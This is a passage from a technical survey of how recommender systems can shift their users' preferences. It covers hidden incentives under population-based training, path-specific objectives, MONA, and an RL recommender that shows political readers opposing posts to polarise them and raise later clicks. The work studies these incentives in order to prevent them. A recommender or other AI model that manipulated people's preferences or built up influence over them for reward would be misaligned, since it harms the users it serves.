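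Neither paper includes a recommender that is trained only once, so neither can separate the effect of retraining from the effect of following recommendations at all. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for restaurants and other food venues in four US metropolitan areas. It simulates 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area on daily schedules recorded by GPS, and runs each recommender for about three years, either retrained weekly or trained only once. With retraining, at least a fifth of the venues lost all their simulated visitors under every algorithm, and in every area more than half of this loss came from the retraining. A venue that drops out of the recent data also drops out of the recommendations, which makes it less likely to recover. These venues may still have other customers, because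 the simulated residents are a small part of the population and everyone else's recorded visits continue.

### Whether anyone's preferences changed

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, preference weights never change, so the induced preference shift is zero in every run. If the ideal recommender took over at the end, each user would choose by the same utilities as at the start, except for items she had already used up. Weng and colleagues also keep people's own choices fixed, by sending a resident who ignores the recommendations to the venue she actually visited at that point in the data.

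The two papers that start from purchase records are harder to classify, because the user's scoring function does change during the run. At each retraining, the program rebuilds it from the simulated purchases, including those that followed a recommendation. Barlacchi and colleagues define the score of item $i$ for user $u$ as

$$V_{u,i} = c_u + G_u \log(1+s_i) + \frac{\lambda}{1+s_i} + \text{noise},$$

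and make her probability of choosing the item proportional to $e^{V_{u,i}/\tau}$. Here $c_u$ is her average number of purchases, $G_u$ is the Gini coefficient of her own purchases, $s_i$ is the item's total sales, $\lambda$ sets a bonus for rare items, and $\tau$ controls how much she explores.

The 2026 paper describes this score as the user's intrinsic preference, but the formula has no term for how well a particular item suits a particular user. The first term is the same for every item, so it cancels out when the user compares them. The rest of the score depends on sales to all users, how concentrated her purchases are, and chance. With $G_u = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, she is about ten times as likely to choose a category with 10,000 past sales as one with 100. Her own history affects which items she considers, because her most frequent purchases make up 40 per cent of the candidate set.

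Only habit and popularity therefore change during the run. If the recommender were switched off after two years, its influence would persist, because it would already have altered the bestsellers and each customer's list of past favourites. The model cannot separate this effect from a lasting change of taste, because it stores no taste apart from the purchase record.

The scoring function also creates its own loop. Popular items attract more purchases and so become more popular, and a customer whose purchases become more concentrated gives popularity more weight. This loop matters for the 2026 paper's finding that each user's consumption becomes less varied over time. Barlacchi and colleagues report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero. At that rate nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the cause.

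Some of the decline may come from calculating the Gini over accumulated purchases. Suppose a shopper always has a one-in-two chance of buying coffee and a one-in-twenty chance of buying each of ten other things. After two purchases, her Gini is 0 whatever she bought. After a hundred, it is about 0.41 if her purchases match those chances, even though her habits haven't changed. The simulated users start with several months of history, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

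### What the real data settle

The purchase records give these simulations realistic starting histories, an initial ranking of items by popularity, and a schedule of how much each user buys each day. Barlacchi and colleagues also estimate each user's $\tau$ from how quickly that user took up new items in the training data. Weng and colleagues use their GPS data to set realistic travel distances and limit how many simulated visitors a venue can take each week.

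Barlacchi and colleagues try adoption rates from 0 to 1 rather than estimating the rate from the purchase data, and they fix the proportions of the candidate set in advance. They acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their choice model leaves out price sensitivity, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty. The starting histories already reflect the feedback loop, since Amazon was recommending products to these customers when they made the purchases.

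Researchers also cannot learn from these data how exposure alters taste. The Amazon records list what people bought, what they paid and where it was shipped, but not what the site had shown them beforehand. To estimate a drift rule, a researcher would need at least a record of what each person saw, including the items they ignored, and some evidence of what they wanted that did not come from the same clicks.

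## A news recommender with a hidden incentive to change its users

Purchase records do not show how exposure alters taste, so anyone simulating that effect has to assume a rule for how preferences drift. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated a small news site where every recommendation changes what readers want and how often they return. They asked whether a recommender designed to be short-sighted can begin to exploit these changes when its developers change the training method but not the objective.

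The idea comes from a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, which argued that a particular kind of training can create a hidden incentive. In the 2020 version, the incentive exists from the start, and the training method determines whether the recommender responds to it.

### Shifts and incentives

Much of machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source that the system's outputs do not affect. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. When a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, its input data shift because of the weather, not because of its predictions. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake does change its own input data, and the change is beneficial. Krueger and colleagues therefore do not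 treat such shifts as good or bad in themselves.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of distributional shift. Let $x$ be the type of user who visits and $y$ the article she clicks. Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, so different people use the service. Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so the same people click on different things. The drift rules in earlier sections all produce concept shift.

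Covariate shift can raise a recommender's score even if its predictions don't improve for any group of users. Suppose it predicts one group's clicks correctly 90 per cent of the time and another's 50 per cent of the time. If each group makes half the visits, its overall accuracy is 70 per cent. If the less predictable readers drift away until they make only a tenth of the visits, overall accuracy rises to 86 per cent.

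An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the example, the incentive to drive away unpredictable readers is present whatever the training method. It stays hidden from a recommender whose training never connects today's recommendation with tomorrow's visitors. A recommender may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles put people off.

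A recommender can still change users' preferences as a side effect when its incentive to do so is hidden. Hiding the incentive also doesn't give the recommender a reason to keep preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer not to give it one, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and they do not want a recommender to resist that.

### Population-based training

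Meta-learning uses one learning process to adjust another. An inner loop trains the recommender in the ordinary way. An outer loop compares the results, then changes how the inner loop trains or the starting point it continues from. The interval $T$ is the number of inner steps between two outer steps.

The experiments mainly use population-based training, a method that runs many learners side by side. After every interval, the outer loop does three things:

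1. It scores every learner.
2. It overwrites the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth.
3. It makes small random changes to every learner's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model.

The copies include both the learner's settings and its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Many other forms of meta-learning adjust only the settings. Population-based training can therefore select directly for a recommender that happens to change its users in a way that improves its performance, even if the inner loop would not have taught it to.

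### Two tests for hidden incentives

When a recommender does not pursue an incentive, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the recommender may have failed to learn. Krueger and colleagues reduce this ambiguity with two environments simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, a programming term for small checks on single pieces of code. In both, a learner can accept a worse score now to make its future data more favourable, and it fails the test if it does.

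In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. The first number always has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous prediction for the first number was above 0.5, in which case the second number is exactly 0.

The best prediction for the current step is 0 for both numbers. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the fixed-variance number increases the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and reduces it by $\sigma^2$ at the next step, so it lowers the total error over time if $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, without accounting for the later reduction.

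The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The learner's reward depends on its current move and the one before it.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 1/2 at the current step and lowers it by 1 at the next. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. A short-sighted learner should defect, so cooperation counts as failure here. The learner's single parameter sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, and gives future rewards no weight.

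Without population-based training, learners passed both tests almost every time. With it, they often failed, especially when the population was large and the interval short. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects, because a population of 1,000 is more likely than one of 10 to contain a learner that does unusually well in the long run, and a short interval gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy it. They also ran versions of the dilemma in which cooperating left the reward at the current step unchanged or raised it, to check whether learners cooperated for some unrelated reason.

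Learners still came to cooperate when $T = 1$, even though the outer loop then scored them on a single reward and its horizon was no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's successive moves. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it benefits from its own earlier move. If the outer loop keeps whichever learners have the highest current reward, it will tend to keep habitual cooperators.

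Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces a neighbour with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the neighbour's previous move was to cooperate, while the original defector earns −1/2. The outer loop then overwrites the original with the copy, and they conclude that the cycle repeats. Their rules imply, however, that at the third step both defectors earn −1/2 while the other three learners still earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators. After a few more steps all five cooperate again.

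To separate the two explanations, they tested one learning algorithm with only a longer time horizon and another with only the correlation. With REINFORCE as the outer loop, trained on the total reward over each interval, learners cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1. A longer time horizon is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, and population-based training is not the only method that can reveal it.

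The algorithm with only the correlation was Q-learning, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. It keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action, called the action's Q-value, and usually takes the action with the higher average. Here it acted at random a tenth of the time. If the previous move were equally likely to be either action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its previous action mostly receives −1/2 when it defects, because it also defected the time before, and 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the time before.

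In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating most of the time, and its averages for cooperating and defecting stayed close together at about −0.07. This happened because an occasional random defection during a cooperative stretch earns 1/2 and makes defecting look better, but once the learner switches to defecting, it earns −1/2 at every step after the first and soon switches back. In the other 20 runs, it settled on defection, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

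The failures depended on a special starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one invented memory of defecting after a defection, which had earned −1/2, and set its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a method that gives no weight to the future can still act as if it did, but the rate of one in three applies only to this initialisation. The main runs lasted 3,000 steps. Where cooperation appeared, it was still present after 50,000 steps, though Krueger and colleagues did not prove that it lasts for ever.

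### Context swapping

The proposed remedy is to move learners between copies of the environment so that they never benefit from the changes they cause. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies, learner $i$ works in copy $(i + t) \bmod N$ at step $t$. It takes one action there, receives one reward and moves on. If $N$ is greater than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

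A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next learner's reward. Because population-based training ranks learners against one another, this makes the cooperator less likely to survive selection. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without meta-learning, and it eliminated the Q-learning failures. It worked less well with only ten learners and selection after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

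### The news environment

The simulated news site has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often users of that type visit, and a list of interests $W_x$ with one entry for each article type. At every step:

1. A user type visits, with probability proportional to $e^{g_x}$.
2. The recommender sees the type and puts one article type, $\hat y$, in the top position.
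3. The user clicks on an article type $y$, with probability proportional to $e^{W_{x,y}}$.

Turning a list of numbers into probabilities in this way is called a softmax. After the visit, the loyalty and interests of that user type change:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + \alpha_2, \qquad W_x \leftarrow \frac{W_x}{\lVert W_x \rVert}.$$

The loyalty rate $\alpha_1$ is 0.03 and the interest rate $\alpha_2$ is 0.003. The final operation rescales the interest vector to length 1, so a gain for one article reduces the other interests in proportion.

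Suppose there are only two articles and a user's interests in them are (0.6, 0.8). If the recommender shows her article 1, her loyalty rises by $0.03 \times 0.6 = 0.018$. If users of her type made 10 per cent of visits before, they now make about 10.2 per cent. Her interest in article 1 rises to 0.603, and rescaling (0.603, 0.8) gives about (0.602, 0.799). Her chance of clicking on article 1 rises from 45.0 to 45.1 per cent. If the recommender had instead shown her favourite, article 2, her loyalty would have risen by 0.024 and her interests would have moved to about (0.599, 0.801).

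Showing a user her favourite article increases her loyalty the most and also strengthens her preference for it. User types that receive well-chosen articles become a larger share of the audience, so the recommender gets more data about them. If a user type's interest in an article is negative, showing that article lowers the type's loyalty.

In these equations, the recommendation does not immediately affect the click. The user chooses from all 10 article types according to her interests, whatever is in the top position. The recommender's task is to predict her choice, and the article it recommends can affect later clicks only by changing interests and loyalty.

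Krueger and colleagues base the loyalty rule on self-selection, people's tendency to seek out what already suits them. They base the interest rule on the illusory truth effect, in which repeated exposure to a statement makes it seem more credible. They cite experiments in which even one exposure to a fake news story made people more likely to believe it. However, the experiments measured only belief, and they assume the link from belief to future interest. The interest rule also applies to every article, even one the user finds dull, so users in this environment never tire of a topic.

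They call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". They also emphasise that the shift occurs "by construction", meaning that the equations change users' interests and loyalty under any recommender. The experiment tests whether the training method affects how fast and how far those changes go.

### What population-based training changed

The recommender is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It learns by gradient descent to predict which article each user type will click, and it samples the article to show from its predicted probabilities. Each trial has 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the site. All copies start with the same users and then diverge.

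Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using the same random seeds for both. The outer loop ranked the recommenders by accuracy every 10 steps and replaced the worst with copies of the best. It did not adjust any settings, so the two conditions differed only in whether recommenders were selected this way.

They measured concept shift by the cosine distance between a user type's initial and current interests. For the user above, moving from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0) would give a distance of 0.4. They measured covariate shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If visits are initially spread evenly over 10 types and one type ends up making all of them, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

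With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Users' interests and the mix of visitors both changed faster, and interests also changed more in total. The user base typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. The mix can't change much after that, so in the long run population-based training has more room to affect interests than to affect who visits.

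These results fit the claim that selection reveals an incentive to change users, but selection also makes the recommenders better at their intended task, which is a simpler explanation for part of the results. Under the update rules, a recommender that finds a user's favourite sooner and shows it more often will raise her loyalty faster and push her interests further in one direction. More accurate recommendations would therefore speed up both shifts even if selection gave no advantage to recommenders that changed their users.

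Krueger and colleagues partly address this by comparing shift at equal accuracy. Recommenders with population-based training caused less shift than those without it below about 60 per cent accuracy, and more above that level. The researchers infer that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive.

The difference could have other explanations, because accuracy is partly a result of the shift. Visitors are easier to predict when nearly all of them are of one type, so recommenders tend to reach high accuracy late in a run, after much of the shift has happened. Recommenders with population-based training also reach any given accuracy sooner, when their users have had less time to change. This alone could explain why they show less shift at low accuracy. A more direct test would keep the selection but stop recommenders from getting credit for changes in their users. *Path-Specific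 Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) later tried this in the same environment.

It is also unclear how selection would find recommenders that change their users, since users change little in a 10-step interval. Even if one user type made all 10 visits and saw the same article each time, its loyalty would rise by at most 0.3 and its interest in that article by at most 0.03. The changes a recommender causes can therefore improve its accuracy only slightly within the same interval. Over hundreds of steps, however, the changes add up, and a recommender whose users have already become predictable will score well in later rounds, like the habitual cooperators in the unit test. Krueger and colleagues separated the effects of a longer horizon from those of correlation only in the unit test, so the news results do not show which matters here.

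The results also depend on visits initially being spread roughly evenly over the user types, and on the loyalty rate being higher than the interest rate. In the main experiment it is ten times as high. Krueger and colleagues tried all six combinations of loyalty rates of 0.01 and 0.1 with interest rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They suggest that when interests change too quickly, the recommender has to keep relearning what people click, and selection has no stable advantage to act on. The two rates enter different equations, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Still, the environment supports the claim about changing preferences mainly when preferences change slowly and the audience changes quickly.

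Context swapping, which had worked in both unit tests, did not noticeably reduce either shift here when combined with population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues had doubted it would suit this environment. Copies of the news site become less alike as their users change, so a recommender that has adapted to one set of readers may do badly with the next, whereas in the unit tests every copy poses the same problem throughout.

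This weakens the case for using the unit tests to choose a remedy, since the one remedy that passed them failed in the only richer environment tried. The tests were better at identifying a training method that causes the problem. Population-based training failed them and also increased the shifts in the news environment, although this is only one training method.

The paper's broader argument is that a performance measure does not fully specify what developers want. In these experiments, the inner loop's objective, the users and the drift rule were the same with and without population-based training. A developer who had checked that the ordinary recommender did not exploit changes in its users could not assume the same after adding an outer loop.

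### An accuracy the published equations do not allow

The threshold of 60 per cent conflicts with the published click rule. The interests of each user type form a vector of length 1, and a softmax turns them into click probabilities. Suppose a user's interest in one article is 1 and her interest in the other nine is 0. Her chance of clicking on that article is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 9e^0} = \frac{2.718}{11.718} \approx 0.23.$$

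The highest possible value is slightly greater, because negative interests in the other articles raise the favourite's probability. With interests of about 0.95 for the favourite and −0.105 for each of the rest, the vector still has length 1 and the probability is about 0.24. A recommender that knew every user perfectly could therefore predict no more than about 24 per cent of clicks. The recommender in the experiment draws its article at random from its predicted probabilities. If those were exactly right, the article would match the click only about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

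The program may have used a different click rule from the one in the paper. Farquhar and colleagues, who say their set-up follows the original, have the user click on the recommended article with probability equal to her interest in it, $W_{x,\hat y}$. This rule allows accuracies well above 60 per cent, since a single interest can be as high as 1. It also fits the published loyalty equation, because a click in their version raises loyalty by $\alpha_1$, which makes the average increase $\alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y}$, as in the original.

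The softmax might also first multiply the interests by some constant. A factor of about 2.5 would be just enough to make 60 per cent reachable. Or the reported accuracy might measure something other than the share of clicks predicted correctly. The later study does not settle which of these is right, because its click rule may be its own simplification.

The discrepancy affects the 60 per cent threshold most. Under the published equations, no recommender could reach the region in which population-based training increased the shift at equal accuracy. The comparison between training methods may well hold under a different click rule, but a simulation programmed from the equations as printed is unlikely to reproduce the reported accuracies.

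## The same news environment with the incentive removed

If selection makes recommenders exploit changes in their users, it should no longer do so when those changes can't raise a recommender's score. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the news environment by calculating each recommender's score as if it had not influenced users' preferences. They kept population-based training, which replaces the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best.

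### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of an environment delicate if it is both hard to write a reward for and open to deliberate manipulation. Political beliefs are an example. A developer who wanted to reward a recommender for giving people the right beliefs would first have to rank beliefs, which may be impossible or unethical. The difficulty can also be legal, since a trading program rewarded for moving a market price might be committing market manipulation.

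The proposal is to give the recommender no incentive to control the delicate part, so that nobody has to decide what it should look like. This is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. For example, some websites make people type a phrase like "Delete my_repo" before deleting a project. This prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete the project, so the project is stable but open to manipulation.

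Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But they add that if the content a person finds most interesting also happens to radicalise her, a recommender designed only to interest her will radicalise her too.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as boxes and arrows. One kind of box stands for the system's action, another for its reward, and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

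Carey and colleagues draw a small diagram of social media. In it, the posts a user sees affect her later opinions, which affect her clicks, and the clicks are the reward. The posts also affect her clicks directly, and her original opinions affect her later ones.

To test for a control incentive on her opinions, suppose the system takes its best action but her opinions turn out as they would have under some other action $d$. Let $U$ be the reward and $X$ her opinions. The incentive exists if, whichever optimal policy the system follows, this substitution changes the expected reward: $\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$. Carey and colleagues prove that the incentive requires a directed path from the action through $X$ to the reward. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the effect on the reward could be zero for some parameter values.

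In the news environment, today's article affects tomorrow's preferences, which affect tomorrow's clicks. Ordinary training scores only today's clicks, so an article's effect on preferences doesn't change its score. Population-based training lets that effect influence which recommenders survive, because recommenders keep their users between rounds of selection and are selected based on later clicks.

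Carey and colleagues remove the arrow from changed opinions to the reward by rewarding the system for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions. The arrow from posts to opinions has to stay, because the recommender cannot do its job without showing people posts.

### Scoring against a default

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives an example in which a system suggests five posts in sequence to a user who leaves the first time she ignores one. She clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but clicking on one panda post makes her certain to click on the rest. Five panda posts bring an expected 2 clicks and five cat posts about 0.97, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the system instead maximises the clicks expected under her original preferences, every panda post has a click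 probability of 0.4, five of them bring only about 0.66 expected clicks, and the system shows cats.

Farquhar and colleagues extend this idea to many steps and call the result a path-specific objective. This objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward through permitted paths. Along the other paths, the delicate state takes the values it would have had under a default action. The recommender can still earn reward by serving users well, but its actions cannot change the preferences used to calculate that reward.

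The first test of the method was a simple puzzle in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. It therefore responds to changes in the delicate state, here the person's position, without having an incentive to cause them.

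The news experiment used three versions of the default.

| Version | Preferences used in the score | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Each user type's interests at the start of the run | A record of the starting interests, and little natural change |
| State baseline | Starting interests, with the favourite article gaining slightly at each step | A rule for how interests normally change |
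| Policy baseline | Interests as they would have been under a random recommender | A simulation of the whole system |

Suppose a reader's interest in cycling rises from 0.6 to 0.7 because the recommender keeps showing her cycling articles. Showing her another one yields 0.7 expected clicks but adds only 0.6 to the fixed-state score. The score would still use 0.6 if her interest had risen for reasons unrelated to the recommender, so this recommender, unlike the agent in the puzzle, gets no reward for adapting to such a change.

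### Why experiments cannot supply the score

In the news environment, good recommendations make readers more loyal, so they visit more often and see more articles, which changes their preferences more. The path-specific objective includes the clicks that come from higher loyalty but excludes those that come from changed preferences. Measuring it directly would require readers whose loyalty reflected the recommender's articles while their preferences developed as if they had seen the default ones, which never happens.

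Randomly assigning readers to two recommenders does not produce people whose loyalty comes from one recommender and whose preferences come from the other, because each group's loyalty and preferences both result from the same articles. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if the action affects some variable that influences the outcome both through a path included in that effect and through one excluded from it. Loyalty is such a variable here. The problem disappears when only one time step matters.

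Extra assumptions about how the variables behave in hypothetical cases can fill the gap. These assumptions are easy to satisfy in a simulation, because the programmer wrote the rule for each variable and can run the rules separately. Designers of a real platform would also need a credible causal diagram, a way to observe preferences, and a decision about which parts of a person's mind count as delicate.

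Even the simpler score based on original opinions is hard to get from clicks. Carey and colleagues suggest training the click model on data from users who each saw only one post, so it cannot learn the effect of earlier posts. The Alignment Forum commenter objects that this would leave very little data per person and could make the recommendations much worse.

### The news experiment

The settings largely follow the original, but with 10 recommendations per step instead of one. Farquhar and colleagues ran each condition with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps per run.

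Only the score used for selection changed. Between rounds, each recommender still learned from the actual clicks of users whose interests had shifted. The comparison included the three path-specific scores, ordinary population-based training, context swapping (which moves recommenders between copies of the site) and a completely random recommender.

All three path-specific scores reduced how much users' interests had changed by the end of training. The reductions were similar, though the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary score, and the extra calculations added less than 15 per cent to training time.

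In the original experiment, selection also made recommenders better at their intended task, which speeds up drift by itself. With the incentive removed, selection continued and accuracy hardly changed, but drift fell. This is better evidence that some of the original drift came from rewarding recommenders for changes in their users.

The fixed-state score could also have reduced drift by favouring recommenders that keep showing people their original favourites. If a user starts with interests of (0.6, 0.8) in two articles and sees only her favourite, her interests approach (0, 1), a cosine distance of 0.2 from where she began. If she sees only the other article, they approach (1, 0), a distance of 0.4. A score tied to her initial tastes would therefore tend to select recommenders that cause less measured drift, even though it does not directly reward keeping her interests the same.

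The mix of users shifted at about the same rate under every method. Farquhar and colleagues intended this because they treated loyalty as something a recommender may legitimately build by giving good service. But a recommender can also raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, and the path-specific scores leave that incentive in place.

Context swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests ended up changing more. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a restricted form of the policy baseline and say it has two faults. A recommender eventually returns to a copy of the site that it has already influenced, so the incentive is weaker but still present. The copies also diverge, so another copy no longer shows what would have happened to a recommender's own users.

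### Users who change anyway

Users' interests changed even under the random recommender, because in this environment seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic. An accurate recommender shows her the same topics more often and so changes her interests faster, whether or not it has an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the environment is unstable and that removing the control incentive is not enough to make it safe.

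The remaining change can be large. In the two-topic example, a recommender trained on the ten-step total raised the user's interest in B from 0.45 to 0.81 when a click on B brought 1.2 minutes of viewing and a click on A brought 1 minute.

If the score always uses her starting interests, A is always worth 0.55 minutes and B 0.54. The recommender therefore shows A every time and has no incentive to change her interests. Her interest in A still rises to 0.84, as it does under a short-sighted recommender.

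With a random recommender as the default, her interest shifts towards B instead. After one random recommendation, her expected interest in A would be 0.545, so A now scores 0.545 minutes and B scores 0.546. B's lead grows at every later step because the random recommender keeps moving her expected interests towards an even split. The trained recommender therefore shows A once and B nine times, which raises her interest in B to 0.77, almost as far as with the original incentive, although the score does not reward changing her interests.

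This happens when the default runs from the start of the simulation. Under the general definition, the default restarts from her current interests at each decision, and the recommender would then show A every time. In all these cases, her interests end up far from where they began.

### Variables that change together

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that the remedy may not even remove the unwanted behaviour. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys it. To prevent this, the designers score each match by the purchases the player would make if her opinion of the weapons had not changed.

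But watching the opponent also teaches her how to use a mace. In the data, every player who overrates the mace has also learned to use it, so a model can predict purchases equally well from either fact. If it relies on what players have learned, keeping their opinions fixed doesn't change its predictions, and the system keeps selling maces in the same way. Carey and colleagues had given a similar warning about variables that act as proxies for one another.

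In the discussion below the post, one of the developers of the diagrams agreed that a system without a control incentive may still influence people as a side effect. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. A reply argued that the danger went beyond side effects, because the system could learn to act as if it were manipulating people on purpose. The news experiment could not have this problem, because the program stores interests and loyalty separately and can replace one without the other. A platform that infers both from the same clicks would have no guarantee of avoiding it.

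### Extensions and alternatives

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane (2023) applied path-specific objectives to two simple games by removing the paths that reward deception. Sahbane also tested an alternative, shielding, which monitors for an unsafe policy and replaces it with a safe one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take another approach in *MONA*. They train each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. The forecast must not depend on what the action actually led to. They prove that this training leaves no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates one on all of them. They also point out that scoring a recommender with a frozen model of its users' preferences is a special case of this method.

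This avoids having to model how preferences evolve, but the system loses any reason to plan ahead in good ways that the overseer does not foresee. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's forecast. As with path-specific objectives, a trained system may still follow a harmful long-term strategy even though its training did not reward it.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a toy adviser that earns extra approval from users who rely on it. The adviser's patience is set on a scale where 1 means valuing future approval as much as present approval. It builds its influence to a third of the maximum with a patience of 0.6, and to eight ninths with a patience of 0.9. Without the extra approval, it has no reason to build influence. A cap on influence does not remove the incentive if the cap leaves room for growth.

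*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural but proposes limits on how far and how fast a system can move a person's expected preferences away from those she would have had under a baseline policy. In the two-topic example, with a random baseline and a maximum gap of 0.1, a recommender that kept showing A would break the limit at the third step. Such a rule would catch side effects that a path-specific objective ignores, but someone has to choose the baseline and the size of the limit. When preferences are hidden, the paper proposes comparing the choices people would make in one fixed situation.

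## A reinforcement learner that polarises simulated political readers

In the news environment, showing a reader her favourite topic wins a click and also changes her interests, so the change may be only a side effect of good recommendations. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) instead simulates readers whose preferences change only when they see posts from the political side they oppose, which they seldom click. A recommender that already has good evidence of a reader's politics and still shows her such posts loses clicks now, and can gain only if she clicks more often later.

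### What counts as user tampering

Evans and Kasirzadeh define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions, preferences or beliefs through recommendations, as part of a policy that increases long-term engagement. They distinguish it from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward is calculated. In their simulation, a click is always worth one point, but the recommender changes how likely the user is to click.

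Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition includes a variable that the recommender never observes, $\theta$, for the user's preferences, opinions and interests, because users with identical records can behave differently. Suppose Alice and Bob have just joined a platform, and each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has the same records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Evans and Kasirzadeh also assume that each recommendation can affect the next value of $\theta$, since what people read influences them.

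They call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender can influence $\theta$ in a way that would raise its expected reward. They say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it acts differently from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on $\theta$.

The second definition is too easy to satisfy if read literally, because training involves chance and two runs in the same world could produce policies that differ in some rarely visited state. In practice, Evans and Kasirzadeh judge exploitation by the overall pattern of recommendations.

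### The simulation

The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The hidden variable consists of three numbers, which are the user's chances of clicking on a post from each source. Training draws each user at random from five types:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
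| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Under the drift rule, a left-wing user's click probabilities change only when she sees a right-wing post. Whether or not she clicks on it, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055. Her other two probabilities stay the same. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users. No probability can rise above 0.75. Centrists' probabilities never change, and no user leaves the platform.

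The recommender sees only six counts: the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number of those the user has clicked. It earns a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor, 0.999, so a click at the last step is worth 97 per cent of a click at the first.

The recommender learns by Q-learning, but unlike the Q-learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it gives weight to future rewards. After every step, it moves its estimated value for the action it took in that state towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Over many episodes, late clicks therefore raise the estimated value of the earlier posts that made them more likely.

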